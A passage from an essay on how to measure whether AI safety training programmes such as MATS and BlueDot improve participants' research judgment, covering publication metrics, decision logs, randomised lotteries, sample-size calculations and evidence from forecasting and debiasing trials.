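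The recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives the largest figures, which cover the whole programme: 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. The average is about 49 citations a paper, but a few highly cited papers could account for most of the citations. These totals are useful to a funder who wants to know whether MATS produces research that people read, but they are almost no help in judging whether a typical fellow chooses good problems.

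Alumni's own explanations don't settle this either. MATS reported that 32 respondents to the late 2025 survey chose increased research or technical skill when asked how MATS had helped them, and 30 chose a stronger CV. Research and technical skill were a single option, so someone who had learned to choose better experiments would have ticked the same box as someone who had only learned to run them faster.

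### Whose idea it was

A paper is better evidence of judgment if its author chose the problem. Only about a quarter of the summer 2023 MATS scholars were entirely free to do so. About half of the scholars had a mentor who discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the others' mentors also engaged with the details. A scholar with an assigned project and a closely involved mentor could publish a good paper without making many important decisions.

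To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that scholars with good judgment produce a paper from 60% of the projects they choose themselves, and scholars with poor judgment from 30%. Suppose also that mentors choose safer projects, which have a 70% chance of producing a paper whatever the scholar's judgment. A reader who initially gives a scholar a 50% chance of having good judgment should raise that to 67% on seeing a paper from a project the scholar chose, but leave it at 50% if the mentor chose the project. If the reader doesn't know who chose it, and both are equally likely, the estimate should rise only to 57%. MATS could therefore learn more about scholars' judgment from its publication record by adding a column for who proposed each project.

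Co-authors make it harder to say who deserves the credit. MATS reported that 63% of scholars had met a research collaborator through the programme, and a collaborator may be the one who noticed that the first experiment was flawed. Computing power also affects research output. MATS offers each summer 2026 fellow a $12,000 computing budget, and a fellow whose mentor can add to this from an AI company's resources can test ideas that others have to drop.

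AI systems now help with much of the remaining work. Claude wrote all 135 proposals that Baig and colleagues asked researchers to judge, and it can write much of the code and draft the paper. The lowest level of BlueDot's August 2024 research quality scale is for projects that lack the depth of "a serious 20-hour effort". With AI help, a participant in 2026 may be able to produce something in an afternoon that looks like 20 hours of effort.

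If AI systems help almost everyone get an experiment working, the differences between projects should depend more on which experiment people chose, which could make projects a better measure of judgment. But participants can also ask an AI system for the research question, so a judge would need to know what the system suggested and why the participant picked one suggestion over the others.

### How much luck there is in one paper

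Even a researcher who works alone and chooses every project will produce papers of very uneven importance. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues examined the publication records of thousands of scientists and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Scientists often publish their most cited paper early in their careers because they publish more papers then.

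The timing of a success is therefore largely a matter of luck, but scientists still differ. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the data, the citations a paper collects over ten years are

c = Q × p,

where Q belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant over a career, and p is luck, which is different for every paper. A scientist with twice the Q can expect twice the citations from a paper with the same luck.

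How accurately a fellow's Q can be estimated from one or two papers depends on how much luck varies. Suppose, for illustration, that luck accounts for 80% of the variation in citations between single papers by different researchers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and Q for 20%. If two researchers have one paper each, the one with the higher Q will have the more cited paper about 65% of the time. With two papers each, the one with the higher Q will have the higher average about 70% of the time, and with 12 papers each, about 83%. Most fellows in the MATS record have at most two papers.

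Q also differs from research judgment because it covers everything about a scientist that affects citations, including technical skill, reputation and a well-funded laboratory. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q for scientists with long publication records, so its stability is weak evidence about how much a newcomer can learn from a course before their first paper. The model concerns citations over ten years, while the MATS programme is only about five years old.

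### Output against training

In the comments on MATS's summer 2023 results, a reader asked which research and which scholars MATS was most excited about. A member of the programme replied that MATS expected most of its impact to come from what scholars did later, and that research during the programme was often a way of making them better researchers. Producing research and training researchers sometimes conflict. Some mentors play down output and encourage scholars to change direction often, so that they develop better taste.

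The reader agreed that later careers mattered more but still thought output was a "pretty decent" way to evaluate people. Doing original, high-quality research in a few months is a strong sign of a scholar's promise, and if a whole cohort produced no useful original work, MATS should consider changing the programme. The reader accepted that a mentor might have given someone a ready-made project.

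The argument is stronger for a cohort than for a single scholar. Luck mostly averages out over 60 people, and it would be strange if none of them had produced anything. But for one person, the mentors' practice is a serious problem. For example, Ana might spend all ten weeks on her first idea and turn it into a modest paper, while Ben tries three ideas for two weeks each, drops them for good reasons, and is four weeks into a promising fourth when the programme ends. Ana would score higher on a count of papers, even if Ben had learned much more about when to drop an idea.

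Rewarding output could also affect what people choose to study. Another commenter pointed out that a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved interpretability, and worried that MATS was favouring work with quick, visible results over more speculative agendas. MATS disagreed, saying that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. Both could be right about different scholars. Two scholars can produce the same evaluation paper even if one chose the project to settle an important question and the other chose it because it would fit into ten weeks.

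### Keeping a record of decisions

Organisers could solve several of these problems by asking participants to record their decisions as they make them. Here is what Ben might write when he starts his project:

| Part of the entry | Ben's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | 12 May: spend two weeks on the paired comparison |
| Options rejected | Ten thousand more safety questions; asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test |
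| Reason | The model would probably pass the safety test either way, and may not answer the question truthfully |
| Forecast | 35% chance of a clear gap |
| When to stop | If two kinds of cue show no gap on 500 pairs each |
| Whose idea | His own, but his mentor suggested the second kind of cue |

Two weeks later, he adds that he found no gap and has stopped. The project may never become a paper, but a reader can see that he had a good reason to try it, knew what would count as failure, and acted on the result. If Ana's record shows that she met her own stopping condition in week two but continued until week six, she should be able to point to something she learned in between that justified continuing.

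A programme could score these records in two ways. Researchers who had not mentored the participant could read an entry without its outcome and judge whether the choice was sensible given what the participant knew that day. This would remove most of the luck from the score, because a sensible choice that turned out badly would still get credit. Staff with no research experience could count the days from when a condition for stopping was met until the participant either stopped or gave a new reason to continue.

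A fellow who records two decisions a week for ten weeks provides 20 examples of judgment instead of one paper. The examples aren't fully independent, since a person who knows one topic well may make good decisions about it all summer and poor ones on the next topic. If two readers each spent ten minutes on every entry, reading all 20 entries from each of 120 fellows would take a total of 800 hours. Reading five randomly chosen entries from each fellow would take 200 hours.

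The readers would still disagree, as the researchers in TASTE did about proposals, and some participants would write better reasons than they had. Participants might also ask an AI system for a list of options to reject. Saving each entry with a date that nobody can change would help, as would discussing one or two entries with the participant. But no format can prevent someone from choosing an easy stopping condition or leaving out embarrassing decisions.

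BlueDot and MATS already collect parts of such a record. BlueDot participants write a proposal and set goals at weekly check-ins, and MATS has its research plans. To measure change during a course, BlueDot could replace one 20-hour project with two 10-hour projects and compare the decisions participants make in each, though 10 hours is too short for many questions. A fellowship could compare the first and last few weeks, as long as readers didn't know which entries came first.

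Getting people to admit their failures may be the hardest part. MATS has kept the staff who look after scholars' wellbeing separate from the staff who evaluate scholars, so that scholars would feel free to ask for help. A record of abandoned projects needs similar protection. If the people who decide on extension funding can read it, a fellow who wasted three weeks on a project has a strong reason to describe the work as a useful pilot study.

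## Separating a course's effect from who enrolled

Even on a valid test of research judgment, higher scores at the end of a course than at the start don't show that the course improved participants' judgment. The course's effect on a participant's score is the difference between their final score and the score they would have got on the same day without the course. Nobody can observe that second score, so the organiser has to estimate it from other people's scores.

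### Other reasons for a higher score

Suppose Ana scores 50 on a test of research judgment on the first day of the course and 58 on the last. She applied because she was already reading a safety paper every weekend, and she would have kept reading if she had been rejected. Halfway through the course, she followed a long online argument about a new study of models that behave differently when they are being tested. By the last day, she knew how long the course's test was and which questions took the most time. Any of these could explain some of her eight extra points.

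Selection alone can make an ineffective programme look effective. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) ran a randomised trial of a learning community for first-year students at a public research university, among students who agreed to take part. They found no discernible effect on whether students stayed on after their first year. When they used observational methods instead, they estimated a large, statistically significant positive effect.

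Dropout can raise a group's average even if no one's score improves. If eight people average 50 at the start and the three lowest scorers, who average 40, drop out, the remaining five have a starting average of 56. Comparing those five with their own first scores removes the false gain of 6 points. But as with end-of-course surveys, the average gain can still be too high if the people who left had been learning the least.

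Teaching to the rubric is harder to spot because participants have learned something. A facilitator who knows that graders reward any mention of a control group will probably mention control groups a lot. By the final week, participants may ask for one in every answer, even for experiments that already have one. Their scores rise, but they are no better at telling which experiment would settle a question. To prevent this, someone outside the course can write the final questions on topics it didn't cover, and not show them to the teaching staff.

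Using an admission test as the starting score can make a good course look bad, because some of the people admitted were lucky that day. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.5 and the people admitted scored, on average, one standard deviation above the average applicant. If they took an equivalent test the next day, they would average only half a standard deviation above it. A course that then raised their judgment by 0.3 standard deviations would appear to have lowered it by 0.2. Organisers can avoid this by testing participants again after admission, before teaching starts, and using that result as the starting score.

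### Designs for an oversubscribed course

Any course can use two equivalent test forms, with half the participants taking each form before the course and the other form afterward. This stops people from reusing answers they remember, but it is the weakest of the designs because everybody takes the course. Any gains from practice with the format, outside reading or participants' existing enthusiasm would still count as effects of the course.

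A waiting-list group removes most of the bias that comes from who enrolled. The organisers admit more people than they can teach, start some of them later, and test everyone before the second group begins. If the first group has gained 8 points and the waiting group 5, the best estimate of the course's effect is 3 points. BlueDot Impact's technical course lasts at most six weeks, so delaying the second group by a month or two would be enough.

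The design is much weaker if participants choose when to start, because the keenest will probably start first. People who know they have a place may also put off their own reading until the course begins, which would make the course look more useful than it is. Once the waiting group has taken the course, no untrained group is left for comparison in a later test.

Organisers can estimate a course's effect by comparing applicants who were just above the admission cut-off with those who were just below it and were rejected. Suppose the course admits everyone who scores at least 70 on their application. Applicants who score 69 and 71 hardly differ, and a different reviewer might have swapped their scores. If scores on the later judgment test rise gradually with application scores up to 69 and then jump by 4 points at 70, the course is the most likely cause of the jump. To use this method, the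 organisers need to score applications numerically, keep to the cut-off, and persuade rejected applicants to take the test.

Exceptions to the cut-off, such as those MATS made in summer 2026, can bias the estimate. If staff make them for people who seem especially promising, those people may have done well anyway. The design also needs more applicants than a lottery because admission is tied so closely to the score. It takes about 2.75 times as many people to measure the same effect with equal precision if application scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is in the middle, and the same straight line fits both sides.

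A lottery among borderline applicants is the strongest of these designs. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 400 places. The organisers admit the best 138, reject the weakest 338, and draw lots among the other 524 for the remaining 262 places. The winners and losers should then be alike on average in every way, including how much they would have read without the course. The result applies only to borderline applicants, but they are the ones whose admission is most in doubt.

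J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a plan for a lottery at the end of a demanding admissions process. Pursuit, a training programme, screens applicants for eligibility, then gives them online assessments, a workshop, a team exercise and an interview. Only applicants who reach the interview and qualify would enter the lottery. Applicants would consent to the study at the start, before they knew whether it would affect them.

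After a lottery, organisers have to compare everyone who won a place, including those who never turn up, with everyone who lost. If they count only the winners who finish, they are again comparing keen people with a mixture of keen and less keen people.

### When to test and who should mark

A test on the last day mostly measures what participants remember from the past few weeks. A second test three months later is better evidence of judgment, because participants will have forgotten the facilitator's favourite phrases and will need to work out the answers. The delay also gives applicants who didn't get a place time to catch up on their own. If they do, the course helped participants improve sooner but had no lasting effect on their judgment.

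More people will have lost touch by then. Losing applicants have less reason to reply than winners, and those who reply may be the ones who stayed most interested in the field. Paying everyone the same generous fee to take the test would help.

Raters shouldn't know who took the course. Removing names isn't always enough, because a phrase such as "theory of change" may reveal that the writer took it. After marking, the organisers can ask the raters to guess which group each answer came from. If the raters guess right much more than half the time, they may have given some answers higher marks because they recognised the course's vocabulary.

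### How many people a trial needs

A reasonable target is a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. That would lift someone from the middle of the untrained group to about the 62nd percentile. If the two groups are the same size, the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With d = 0.3, this comes to 175 people per group.

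That assumes a perfectly reliable test. If reliability is only 0.5, half the variation in scores is noise, so a true gain of 0.3 standard deviations in judgment is only 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21, standard deviations in test scores. The number of people needed doubles to 349. A pretest can reduce that number because the organisers can adjust for who was already ahead. If the pretest correlates with the final test at r, the number needed is 1 − r² times what it was, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 349 to 262.

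| Conditions | People per group |
|---|---|
| Perfect test | 175 |
| Reliability of 0.5 | 349 |
| Reliability of 0.5, with a pretest correlating 0.5 with the final test | 262 |
| The same, but 30% of those offered a place never start | 534 |

The third row is optimistic because two tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at 0.5 only if nobody's true judgment changes relative to anyone else's. If people's true judgment at the first test correlates at 0.8 with their true judgment at the second, the scores correlate at 0.4 and each group needs 293 people. Doubling the length of the final test should raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.67, which reduces the number needed in each group from 349 to 262. A longer final test is a good alternative to a pretest for an organiser who worries that a pretest gives people practice.

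The first three rows also assume that everyone takes the course they were offered and sits the final test, and that participants' scores are independent. But people in the same discussion group share a facilitator, which can make their scores more alike. If groups have eight members and 5% of the variation in scores comes from group membership, the required sample rises from 262 to about 308. In the last row, 30% of winners don't turn up and gain nothing, so the average gain among winners falls from 0.3 to 0.21 and the trial needs twice as many people.

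Few AI safety programmes are this large. ARENA's two cohorts in the first half of 2026 had under 30 people each, so reaching 262 would take about ten such cohorts. With 27 participants and 27 people in a comparison group, the same test and pretest would reliably detect only a gain of more than 0.9 standard deviations. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, so it would need more than two cohorts, and its mentors choose their own fellows and would probably not accept a random draw. BlueDot is the best candidate because the 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people and BlueDot now has more than enough applicants for its AGI Strategy course to hold a draw.

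### An hour of training in forecasting

The Good Judgment Project showed that a randomised trial can detect an improvement in one kind of judgment. This university-based team competed in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each year, forecasters received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and chose which to answer.

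The project randomly assigned people to training or no training. The training changed from year to year but never took more than about an hour. It covered how to start a forecast from the frequency of similar past events, how far to adjust it for new evidence, and common biases. In the first year, another version taught people to think through scenarios and question their assumptions.

| Tournament | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
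|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 (probability) and 113 (scenarios) | 152 | 10% and 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones every year, and their advantage lasted from the start of a tournament to its end. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations in the second year and 0.3 in the third and fourth, so a gain of 0.3 is a realistic target for a good course. Practice alone explains little of the difference, since forecasters who returned for another year were more accurate than newcomers only if they had received the training.

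The results cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who continued, the groups being compared were no longer quite random. In the first year, trained forecasters also updated their answers more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. They may have gained some accuracy from extra effort, though they reported spending no more time on forecasting each week than the untrained group.

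The principle most closely linked to accuracy was the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before. An AI safety course could teach this in an hour. It would help participants guess how often new methods work, but it would help them less with thinking of experiments.

### A case with no warning

The forecasters knew they were being scored, but researchers usually have to notice for themselves when they are looking for evidence on only one side. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training still works when people aren't told they are being tested. The subjects were graduate business students at HEC Paris who signed up for free training in "managerial decision-making ability".

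The training was a detective video game that took 80 to 100 minutes. Players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions that tempted them to look only for evidence supporting their first theory. After each level, the game explained their mistakes and gave them practice problems.

Before or after their session, the students worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes, with a different teacher. Sellier and colleagues modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In it, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The prize money favoured racing. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed suggested no pattern on its own. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

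Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described trained students as 29% less likely to choose wrongly. The journal's current abstract gives 19%, which fits the raw figures.

Two coders who didn't know which students had been trained counted the arguments in the students' written explanations. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They were also less confident in their decisions, so an organiser relying on a confidence survey might have concluded that the training had failed.

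The students chose their own training dates, so the study compared earlier and later trainees without assigning them at random. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, either because more reflective students signed up earlier or because the training game made them more reflective. Adjusting for scores on that test, grades and work experience did not remove the effect. Sellier and colleagues then looked only at the 94 students who had played within three days of the case, before or after. In this group, 48% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 73% of the untrained students.

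The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the 57 students who worked on the case about six weeks or more after training, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained up to 11 days before and 72.2% of untrained students. With so few people in the later group, its difference from either of the other groups could be due to chance. All the training sessions took place within 20 days, so by the time the later group got the case, their only untrained classmates would have been people who had missed their session.

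An AI safety course could copy the hidden test. A month after the course, alumni might receive an apparently unrelated invitation to comment on a draft research plan. The plan's proposed experiment would give the same result whether or not the team's theory was true, and the organisers would count how many alumni noticed. Participants should agree at the start that the organisers may test them without warning, and the organisers should explain the exercise afterwards, as Sellier and colleagues did.

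### No trial of an AI safety course

Nobody appears to have published a randomised or controlled evaluation of an AI safety course, for research judgment or any other outcome. The audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work* adds that none of the 17 programmes chose its outcome measures before a cohort began, and that those that mention what would have happened without the programme all rely on participants' own guesses. Yet all 17 reject most applicants, score applications numerically and keep contact details, so they already have much of what they need to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off.

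Two organisations in neighbouring fields have tried admitting people by lottery. In 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, randomly admitted 15 applicants and kept 17 as a comparison group. A year later, it found no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise among those admitted. Its staff knew that with so few people they could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. None of those three outcomes measures judgment, either.

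The closer precedent is a nine-week online course on effective animal advocacy and career planning. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how the charity Animal Advocacy Careers randomly invited 161 of its 321 applicants and turned down the rest. Of those invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of the course and 42 completed all of it. Six months later, the invited group had on average made more promising changes to their career plans, but not to their attitudes.

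More people in the comparison group than in the invited group didn't answer the second survey, so the difference may partly reflect who replied. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects about as large, but none was statistically significant. The charity also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on survey replies. A similar check isn't possible for a judgment test, because people who don't take the test have no score.

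### Cost, fairness and changing courses

A randomised trial of a course need not be as expensive as organisers might fear, because most of the money would go on tests. Paying 524 people £50 for each of two tests would cost £52,400. If two raters each spent 15 minutes on every final answer, at the £30 an hour BlueDot offered its project judges, marking would add about £7,900. By comparison, METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. That trial had 153 participants, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but it involved eight weeks of wet-lab work.

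That is roughly £60,000, excluding the cost of writing the test and managing the study. This is a large sum for a free course but a small one for a funder who supports several. A researcher who helped run Active Site's trial wrote in the METR post that the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well, not cost. A small course team that already has to recruit facilitators and read applications may not have anyone free to run one.

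Fairness to rejected applicants is a stronger objection to a lottery, but it depends on why the course rejects people. If there are 400 places and 1,000 applicants, 600 people will be rejected with or without a lottery. Near the cut-off, where reviewers can hardly tell applicants apart, a lottery is arguably fairer than a ranking that depends on who read the form. But if a course has room for everyone it considers qualified, a lottery would deny qualified people places for the sake of the study, so a waiting list is the better choice.

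Applicants who lose a draw can also miss out on more than the teaching. BlueDot Impact scouts for promising participants during its courses, introduces them to hiring managers and gives some of them grants. A study of judgment doesn't require withholding these, so BlueDot could consider people who lost the draw for the same introductions and grants. J-PAL suggests recruiting harder if a study needs more qualified applicants. Organizers of a free course should be careful with this advice, because it could mean recruiting applicants mainly to reject half of them.

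Courses also change quickly. The June 2024 alignment course included a new session on robustness, unlearning and control, and Jones wrote that more significant changes would follow in October. If it took a year to gather enough participants, the trial would evaluate a course that no longer existed. Even the subject can change in that time. AI companies released four new frontier models while Active Site was running its trial.

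The Good Judgment Project revised its training every year and still learned that training of this kind worked, because each year's trained forecasters had their own untrained comparison group. A course that also changes between rounds could hold a small lottery for places in every round, compare applicants who won a place with those who didn't within that round, and then average the results across rounds. The average would estimate the effect of a general approach to teaching judgment rather than of one syllabus, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for next year's version.

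Organisers who mainly want to improve the course can accept every applicant and randomly assign them to different versions of it. For example, half the discussion groups could spend an hour choosing between experiments while the others hear a talk on the same papers. This wouldn't show whether the course is better than no course, and the difference between two versions will usually be smaller than the effect of the whole course. Detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations takes four times as many people as detecting 0.3, or more than 1,000 per version even with the pretest.
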